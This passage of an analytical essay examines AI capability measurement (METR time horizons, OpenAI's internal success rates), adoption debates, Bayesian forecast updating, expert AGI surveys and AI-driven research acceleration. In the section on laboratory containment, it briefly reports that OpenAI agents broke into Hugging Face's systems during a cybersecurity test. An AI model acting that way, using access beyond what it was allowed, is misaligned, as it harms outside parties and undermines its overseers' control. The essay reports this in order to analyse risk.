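The confidence intervals widen as the time horizons lengthen. METR's January collection had 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives this as a reason not to take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, and adds that the model was near the limit of what the test could measure. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Without them, the data can put a lower limit on its ability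 but hardly any upper limit. This is why METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR changed its task collection in January, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, which made progress look faster. Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* thought noise had inflated Opus 4.6's estimate at the 50% success level, because it was far above the earlier trend while the estimate at the 80% level was roughly on it.

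METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, which would continue the fast pace since 2024. But the one-week figure is second-hand, has no success rate or margin of error, and is much less reliable than the values for 2025.

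### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR itself says that a horizon of a week does not mean that AI can replace an employee for a week. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas an employee's work usually depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and cooperation with other people.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, uses METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work to argue that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A computer scores every task, so none can depend much on good judgment. The model never has to coordinate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. Lee adds that people in real workplaces may not know at the start what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

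METR found that AI agents (models that use tools such as a code editor to carry out tasks in many steps) did worse on its messier tasks. They also did substantially worse when METR assessed the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, which a program can pass even if it is too badly organised to use.

The human timings are another reason for caution. METR's professionals start each task new to the project, and someone who already knew it would be faster. METR says its timings probably overestimate how long an expert needs, by as much as ten times according to one estimate. A task that METR counts as two hours might then take an experienced employee 12 minutes.

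Witkin is right that the graph does not measure jobs, but "almost nothing" goes too far. METR kept testing models on comparable tasks, and the models improved from doing a few minutes of work to doing many hours. METR also found similar exponential growth outside software, although the horizons were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model might manage a week of one kind of work and a few minutes of another.

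METR's November tests covered work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The first test was demanding because designing such tests is METR's speciality, and a less expert judge might have accepted more of them. But models' weakness at work that requires judgment is unsurprising, because developers can train them more easily on work that a computer can check, and it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

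### Success rates inside AI companies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that figures from OpenAI and Google are now better evidence than METR's. The figures cover how often AI agents succeed at tasks from the companies' own staff. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. At the same success rate, METR's chart gives a task length of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam concludes that the well-known graphs are "badly misleading" about what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

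OpenAI published its first figures in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier went through researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimated how long a person would have needed for each task, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

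In November OpenAI published a follow-up post, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, with a longer series and a revised method. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks agents finished without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

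Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but the chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show the pace of progress at Google.

The METR-style estimates and the companies' internal figures may be closer than Naam concludes. He calculates that the METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But he gets those longer horizons from a rule of thumb, that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and not from METR's measurements. For OpenAI, whose internal figure is 16 minutes, this gives a horizon of nearly nine hours, more than double the four hours on METR's chart. Part of the gap therefore depends on whether the rule of thumb still holds for newer models.

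The two kinds of figures may also refer to different people. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a job would take a researcher who already knows the project, its estimate will be much shorter than METR's for the same job. A tenfold difference would reduce the four hours on METR's chart to 24 minutes, close to Naam's 16. It would reduce the extrapolated nine hours to 53 minutes, still about three times Naam's figure. Tenfold is the high end of the estimates, though, so the real gap is probably larger.

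OpenAI's researchers also give their agents unclear requests and problems that may have no solution, whereas METR removes confusing tasks from its collection. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this difference and for faults in the agents' tools. He could not run METR's controlled test, which gives every model the same tasks. As an agent improves, a researcher may give it harder work, which lowers its success rate, or may learn which jobs suit it, which raises the rate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement.

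Another reason for the disagreement is the use of the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon. Both can be roughly estimated by applying METR's formula to OpenAI's two published success rates for each month. The calculation below treats each range of task lengths as a single length near its middle (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
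| Success at tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The October result for 80% matches Naam's number partly by luck, because he also made his adjustments and two rounded percentages are very little data for fitting a curve. The 80% values are particularly uncertain because they refer to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Still, the implied 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Agents became much better at long tasks but could still fail at short ones.

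So Naam can correctly report slow growth at OpenAI between June and October while METR correctly reports fast growth. For someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised, an 80% success rate is a more useful threshold than 50%, but even 80% is low for many jobs. If a project has five stages and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each, it has only a 33% chance of completing all five without a correction. But a 50% success rate can be very useful where checking takes little effort. A researcher can start ten experiments, discard the failures and keep the rest. Success at a software task is often easy to check and failure easy to undo, which isn't true of a military operation.

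Success rates also vary widely between types of work at the same company. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents completed 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models. They did better at communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%). Researchers often had to supervise them closely because work that looked finished contained mistakes that took a lot of effort to correct.

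All of this work is done at AI companies, largely on computers, by people who know the agents well. This setting is among the most favourable for AI, and the work covers far less than the full range of human mental tasks. If an agent in this setting still fails at more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks without help, today's systems are some distance from general intelligence as defined here. But the same data give no reason to think that distance will stay large for long.

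### Doing more and achieving more

A worker who can hand over half of their tasks does not necessarily get twice as much done. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer for speed was three times. For value, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

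AI can save a lot of time without adding much value, because people start using it for tasks that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an afternoon instead of two weeks, but the display adds very little value if it hardly matters to the project.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey, and they may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. In an earlier METR experiment, 16 software developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

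Spending on AI is also a poor guide to results. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September, and the top tenth of users used at least $23,000 worth each. Use on this scale suggests that OpenAI gets some benefit, but the company pays its own costs rather than list prices, and its activity figures do not establish that science is moving faster by the same proportion. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the new bottleneck.

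These results suggest that AI was already making some skilled workers substantially more productive in 2026, though probably by less than they thought. The results do not show AI's effect on the whole economy, because programmers and researchers are a small part of it and adopted these tools early.

### Slow diffusion

An AI system may be able to do a job years before anyone uses it for that job. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make this point central to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the AI Futures Project quotes at length in a reply. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from diffusion, the spread of a technology from the laboratory to ordinary use. They think benefits and risks both arise mainly from use, so they argue that rapid progress in methods need not affect the world quickly.

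Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence largely from decisions in which mistakes can do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individual people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. They argue that safety is a major reason, because institutions find it hard to test a complicated model for every situation that might arise. Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

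AI systems can't always gain experience quickly either. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they practise on roads, where an error may kill someone. Developers could therefore expand the practice only gradually, and this took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever AI needs new knowledge about people and organisations, because society will not allow unlimited experiments with medicines or economic policy.

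They also doubt that the rapid spread of chatbots shows much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but most of them used it only occasionally, and it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers spread more slowly, reaching only 20% of adults after three years, but they were expensive, whereas anyone with a browser could try a chatbot.

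The AI Futures Project answers that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital has to hold meetings, buy a sepsis tool and train its staff, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without any of that. The project cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. People can give language models instructions in ordinary language, so they can start using them without waiting for their employers, and sometimes against company rules.

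The project also doesn't accept that machines had to take two decades to learn to drive. Teenagers learn in a few months of irregular practice, so the delay may reflect how much data the machines of the time needed. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need far less practice on the road. This is a fair objection to assuming that past delays must recur, but it relies on an improvement in learning that developers still have to achieve. More efficient learning also wouldn't remove the legal and political reasons for caution.

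Both sides have a point, because the high percentages measure how many people ask AI for advice, while the low share of working hours shows how little of their work they had handed over by 2024. A doctor who types in a treatment plan and asks whether anything looks wrong has adopted AI but still makes the decision. Hours can understate AI's influence, though. The AI Futures Project points out that an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session.

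Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case on ordinary economic effects, such as mass unemployment, because those effects require millions of employers to reorganise their work, and many have good reasons to do so slowly.

### A dangerous system in the laboratory

Superintelligence risk does not depend on millions of employers adopting AI. The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. The project thinks AI companies matter most at first because they could use their models to build better ones. These companies know the technology, face little regulation and can start using a model as soon as it works.

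OpenAI's experience supports the claim about speed. According to Infobae, by October each of its researchers was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. An insurance company might take those five months to approve a trial. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy is therefore weak evidence of slow adoption inside an AI company.

Naam's evidence counts more strongly against the idea that the danger is close, because it comes from inside the AI companies. If agents there remain unreliable at short tasks, the companies will find it harder to hand research over to them entirely, however quickly they adopt each new model. OpenAI's success rates are therefore a better guide to how near a dangerous system is than the share of ordinary firms that use chatbots.

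Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a system confined to a laboratory has little power, however intelligent it is. They argue that the effects of AI depend on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. On this view, a company could own an extremely capable model without endangering anyone, as long as it controlled what the model could access.

Companies have not always managed to contain their AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training and tightened the restrictions on its research systems. The agents were not superintelligent, and the break-in was nowhere near a permanent loss of human control, but it shows that a company can fail to contain a system that it has not released to customers.

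The public also sees a company's best systems late. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic, which METR investigated for 11 weeks, had three internal models better than any the public had seen. The first finished training in July and the last between September and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that the recent acceleration becomes visible only when one counts internal models.

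Outsiders cannot easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and wants AI companies to compete in publishing data like OpenAI's. Until they do, people who judge the danger by the AI they use at work are relying on models that may be months behind the most advanced ones.

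## How new advances should change a forecast

How much a new advance should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster already expected. People who hear that a new AI model can work alone for twice as long as the last one often conclude that superintelligence is closer than they thought. They have learned a good deal if they expected progress to stall, but almost nothing if they already expected that length to double every few months.

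### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the right size for such a change of mind. It compares how likely the news was if a hypothesis is true with how likely it was if the hypothesis is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the news if true ÷ chance of the news if false)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AGI will arrive before 2036 and a 70% chance that it will arrive later or never. She is waiting to see whether an AI agent can complete a month-long research project by the end of next year. She gives this an 80% chance if AGI will arrive before 2036 and a 40% chance otherwise.

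Out of 100 imaginary futures, 30 are early, and the milestone happens in 24 of them. The other 70 are late, and it happens in 28 of them. If she sees the milestone, she is in one of the 52 futures where it happens, 24 of which are early, so her probability of an early future rises from 30% to 46%. If the deadline passes without the milestone, she is in one of the other 48, only 6 of which are early, so her probability falls to 12.5%.

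Now suppose she thinks the milestone has an 80% chance of happening whether superintelligence comes early or late. It then happens in 24 early futures and 56 late ones, and 24 out of 80 is 30%, the same as before. The milestone may be impressive and may put people out of work, but it gives her no reason to change her forecast.

Two people can therefore agree that a result is genuine and still draw different conclusions from it. A follower of LeCun who thinks language models will keep mastering tests but never reach general intelligence already expects them to master the next one, so that success gives this person little reason to change their forecast. The first-step fallacy can be described as the mistake of assuming that early successes are rare among approaches that never reach their goal.

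The two possible changes also have to balance. The forecaster has a 52% chance of moving up to 46% and a 48% chance of moving down to 12.5%, for a weighted average of 30%. If a breakthrough would make her forecast date earlier, the absence of one has to make it later. Someone who moves the date earlier after every breakthrough but leaves it alone after every quiet year is breaking this rule.

The forecaster can also easily count the same news several times. A milestone that is twice as likely if AGI is coming early as if it isn't raises her estimate from 30% to 46%, and ten unrelated ones would raise it above 99%. But ten benchmark records set by a single new model are not unrelated. Epoch AI found that benchmark scores tend to rise together, so anyone who has seen the first few results could have guessed most of the others.

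Researchers sometimes ask forecasters in advance how much a milestone would change their estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether AI progress might soon speed up so much that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median specialist in AI forecasting gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record of prediction, gave it 8%. Estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI already did month-long research projects better than human researchers. If the 18% was the superforecasters' figure, as the increase suggests, they considered the milestone about two and a half times as likely if progress was about to speed up as if it was not.

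### A test case from 2026

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd considered how to interpret one very strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model appeared about two months after Claude Opus 4.6 but represented roughly six months of progress on Anthropic's own capabilities index.

Todd considered four explanations. Mythos might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up where it had lagged. Anthropic might have trained it with an unusually large increase in computing power, which the company could not keep repeating. (Mythos cost customers about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model.) Mythos might have learned general skills of planning and correcting errors, so that later models would pull further and further ahead of the trend. Or AI might already have made Anthropic's researchers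 so productive that research was speeding up.

Mythos would be strong under any of these explanations, so its strength did little to help Todd choose between them, although he thought the fluke and the big training run most plausible. The explanations imply different future results, so he listed some to watch for, including the model's time horizon at an 80% success rate. Extrapolating from Anthropic's index, he calculated that this should be about six hours.

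METR's figure, published on 8 May, was 3 hours and 6 minutes. For anyone who had expected six hours, this was evidence against an acceleration. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, still open that day, in which the median expert predicted that the longest such horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of December. AI had nearly reached that level with seven months left, so by the experts' standard the same measurement showed surprisingly fast progress.

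### The passing of time

The time left before a forecast date also shrinks as years pass. If someone expected AGI in 2061 when asked in 2016, and still expects it in 2061 when asked in 2026, the wait has fallen from 45 years to 35, even though nothing surprised them. The act-by date is also ten years closer, though it hasn't changed.

A forecaster's expected date for AGI should move slightly later with each year that passes without it, even if progress goes exactly as she expected. Suppose she thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the 20 years from 2027 to 2046. The halfway point is the end of 2036, ten years from the start of 2027. If 2027 passes without AGI, 19 possible years remain, and the halfway point moves to the middle of 2037, nine and a half years away. Her expected date is now half a year later, and her expected wait is half a year shorter. A headline could truthfully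 report either change while making it sound like a discovery about AI.

### How forecasts have moved

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has been asking AI researchers for their forecasts since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, and its 2023 survey, which had 2,778. All had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. AI Impacts asked them when there would be high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told them to consider only whether machines could do the work, even if nobody used them for it, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science.

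In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2061. In 2022, the date was 2060. The wait was seven years shorter, but six of those years had simply passed. In 2023, the date was 2047, which was 13 years earlier than the forecast made little more than a year before. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. AI Impacts invited authors from more conferences in 2023, but this does not explain the change, because researchers from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the rest.

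AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date had moved again, to 2042, with 1,580 respondents in the analysis. The wait fell from 24 years to 18. One year of that drop is due to the passing of time, and the other five reflect a change of opinion. But AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 were released. The sample also probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

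Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later. Its median forecast for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. By July 2026, the median for the first general AI system had risen to October 2032, with about 1,900 forecasters. The median date was therefore about six years away in both 2025 and 2026. Part of the rise should be expected after a year without AGI. The rest could reflect disappointment with the year's progress, or merely a change in who was forecasting.

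The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters. In April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Reports tend to leave out that condition. A rough calculation from the published figures, which includes the 20% chance that it does not happen, suggests that the experts' overall probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

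The panel also now expects AI to matter more. In the summer of 2025, the most common view among the superforecasters who answered both times was that by 2040 AI would be a "technology of the decade", about as important as credit cards. Nine months later, their most common view was that it would be a "technology of the century", like electricity.

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. By the end of 2025, its authors had moved their estimates later. The project also runs a yearly forecasting survey that anyone can take. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the 2025 participants gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. People who seek out a survey by this group probably expect AGI sooner than most people do.

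| Forecast | Who answered | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | The same | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Panel of experts | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
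| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | The first general AI system exists | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Volunteers | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |

### Definitions and wording

AI Impacts also asked some of its respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. In the 2023 survey, the answer for occupations was 2116, almost 70 years later than for tasks. In the latest survey, it was 2098, a gap of 56 years.

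Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that people in the occupations group first had to give dates for automating the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may make full automation seem further off than thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

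Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned half of its respondents to name the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half to give its probability by a given year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) compares the two groups' answers about when machines could do every task. Among respondents who named a year, the median forecast was a 50% chance within 20 years. Among those who gave a probability, the median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. Because the groups were random, the doubling from 20 to 40 years can be attributed to the wording alone.

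Adamczewski combined the answers for tasks and occupations and took the median instead of the average. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He is unsure that the median is the better choice, but his results show how much the famous date of 2047 depends on which question a journalist picks. These medians also hide a lot of disagreement. For 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1% and another quarter above 60%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

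Stricter definitions of AGI lead to later forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a human worker. A system that met this standard in every field except tax law, or that matched the performance but at six times the cost of a human worker, would not qualify.

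The news outlet Cybernews used a looser definition of AGI when it surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. It asked about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. The Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said such a system already exists, and another 24.3% expected one within two years. The sample is small. Someone could also easily give either answer and still expect the institute's version of AGI to take decades.

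Definitions do not fully explain the differences between these forecasts. The groups also disagree about how fast AI will progress. AI Impacts' respondents gave an earlier date than the Forecasting Research Institute's, even though AI Impacts asks about a harder goal that covers every task, including physical work. The AI Futures Project's volunteers gave the earliest date of all for AI that beats people at every cognitive task.

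The institute's panel has given answers that are hard to reconcile. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, reports that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI that outcompetes any human software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. The experts' more recent answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, although AGI as the institute defines it hardly seems more difficult to achieve than the "rapid" scenario. A reader argued in reply that the announcement misreports the earlier answers, so the inconsistency may come from the announcement rather than the panel.

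These dates are not forecasts of superintelligence. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years, and within thirty years, of machines being able to do every task. The median answers were 10% and 60%. Someone who accepts the 2047 forecast can therefore still expect superintelligence to come much later or never.

### Forecasts that were too late, and too early

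In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI benchmarks. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022. It solved about 50%, a score they had not expected until 2025. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also underestimated Mythos. They expected models to reach an eight-hour time horizon at an 80% success rate in 2030, although that is fewer than two doublings from METR's May figure.

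Researchers may have made a bigger mistake about mathematics. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. According to the newsletter Telling the Future, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. If the proof holds up, AI solved a long-standing open problem decades earlier than respondents expected.

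The opposite mistake, predicting advances too early, is older. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023. Good's date of 1978 and many of the dates predicted for self-driving cars were also too early.

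Ordinary researchers have been too optimistic as well. In 2016, AI Impacts asked them when machines would be able to do 18 specific tasks, and it later repeated the questions. By 2023, the expected date had moved earlier for 3 tasks and later for 15. Respondents also gave later dates for when machines could replace surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople, but an earlier date for AI researchers.

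The forecasts that proved too cautious were mostly about tests with clear scores, and the more recent ones were about software and mathematics. They are good evidence that experts have underestimated how fast AI improves at that kind of work, but much weaker evidence about work that requires judgment, and so about general intelligence.

The failed predictions of human-level AI show that brilliant people have repeatedly mistaken a recent success for a sign that it was near. They do not show that forecasts of AGI are usually too early, because until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can fail. For example, a forecast that AGI would come by 1985 failed in 1985, but a forecast that it will come in 2090 cannot turn out to be too late unless AGI arrives before then. This would be true even if most experts expected AGI far too late.

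Accurate short-term predictions can also be weak evidence for a long-term forecast. The people who took the AI Futures Project's survey for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, although they underestimated the industry's revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. By Bayes' rule, their accuracy on benchmarks favours their AGI date of 2030 over a date of 2060 only to the extent that people who expected 2060 would have predicted different scores. Those people could have predicted the same scores by extending the same trend lines by a year.

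### The fire alarm that never rings

Some people intend to wait until the evidence is strong enough for experts to agree that AGI is near. Yudkowsky argued in his October 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" that this agreement would not come in time.

He began with an experiment, published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported it. When three students were in the room, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it just 10% of the time. People do not want to look foolish by panicking, so they check how others are reacting and see them apparently keeping calm.

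Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm bell, which often rings only for a drill. Yudkowsky argues that the bell is useful because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave the building without embarrassment. He expected no event before AGI itself to give people the same kind of shared signal about AI.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that even the inventors of a technology can think it distant shortly before they succeed. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and he flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% sure in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky also thought that researchers would keep finding AI frustrating until very late, because they spend their days on what doesn't work yet. Since nobody knows how many more breakthroughs AGI requires, each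 new one leaves people nearly as uncertain as before.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them said that programs would not reach 80% or 90% on a test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Scores jumped within months, though not yet to 80%. Yudkowsky argued that people who are sure AGI is far away often cannot name a much easier achievement that they are equally sure is far away.

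People remember his historical cases, Wright and Fermi, because both men turned out to be wrong. Other experts have correctly said that a technology was far off, but people rarely retell those predictions. Without a count of both kinds of prediction, his two cases show only that a technology can arrive suddenly.

A more serious objection is that no observation seems able to weaken the claim. Yudkowsky expected both disagreement and calm among experts. A theory that fits everything people might see gives them no guidance about when to act. If experts are as likely to disagree when AGI is near as when it is far, then by Bayes' rule their disagreement should not change anyone's forecast of when it will arrive. Yudkowsky can rightly use this point against someone who argues that AGI must be far away because experts have not agreed that it is close. But nobody can use it to argue that AGI is near,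 and he said he was not claiming to know that.

The essay predicts that no advance short of AGI will make it respectable to voice concern openly. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, disputed this in a 2021 essay. She argued that alarm can build up from many smaller signals, such as a warning from a respected scientist, without one decisive signal.

Events since then largely support her. Researchers moved their forecast dates by 13 years soon after ChatGPT appeared. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The heads of three competing companies could hardly have said this in 2017 without embarrassment.

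Yet researchers still disagree. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked them in its latest survey what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The Forecasting Research Institute makes agreement part of its definition of AGI by asking when most of its panel will accept that AGI exists. If Yudkowsky is right about how slowly experts come to agree, AGI could arrive some years before the date the panel gives.

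## AI that speeds up AI research

Most kinds of automation are at best a clue to when superintelligence will arrive. Automating AI research can also change when it arrives, because that research produces better AI. An AI system that finds a cheaper way to train AI makes its successor easier to build, whereas a welding robot makes cars, which don't help anyone build a better welding robot.

Engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI may differ from earlier technologies that helped to improve themselves in how much of the work it can take over. A chip-design program speeds up one part of the job and leaves the rest to people. If AI systems took over every part of AI research, the speed at which people work would no longer limit it. This could lead to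 an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic are both automating this research.

### The feedback loop

The loop starts with AI systems that do some of the work of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments. This work leads to software advances (better algorithms, training data and code), which make the next AI system more capable or cheaper to run. The company then has more or better AI labour on the same chips, and can use it to look for the next advance.

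Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 copies of an AI researcher. If the copies find a way to halve the computing power each one needs, the company can run 2,000 of them on the same chips. If they instead find a way to train a better researcher, the company still has 1,000 copies, but each gets more done.

Better chips would help too, but manufacturers need years to design them and build the factories. A company can use an improved model for research almost as soon as training ends, so Chan and colleagues focus on an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

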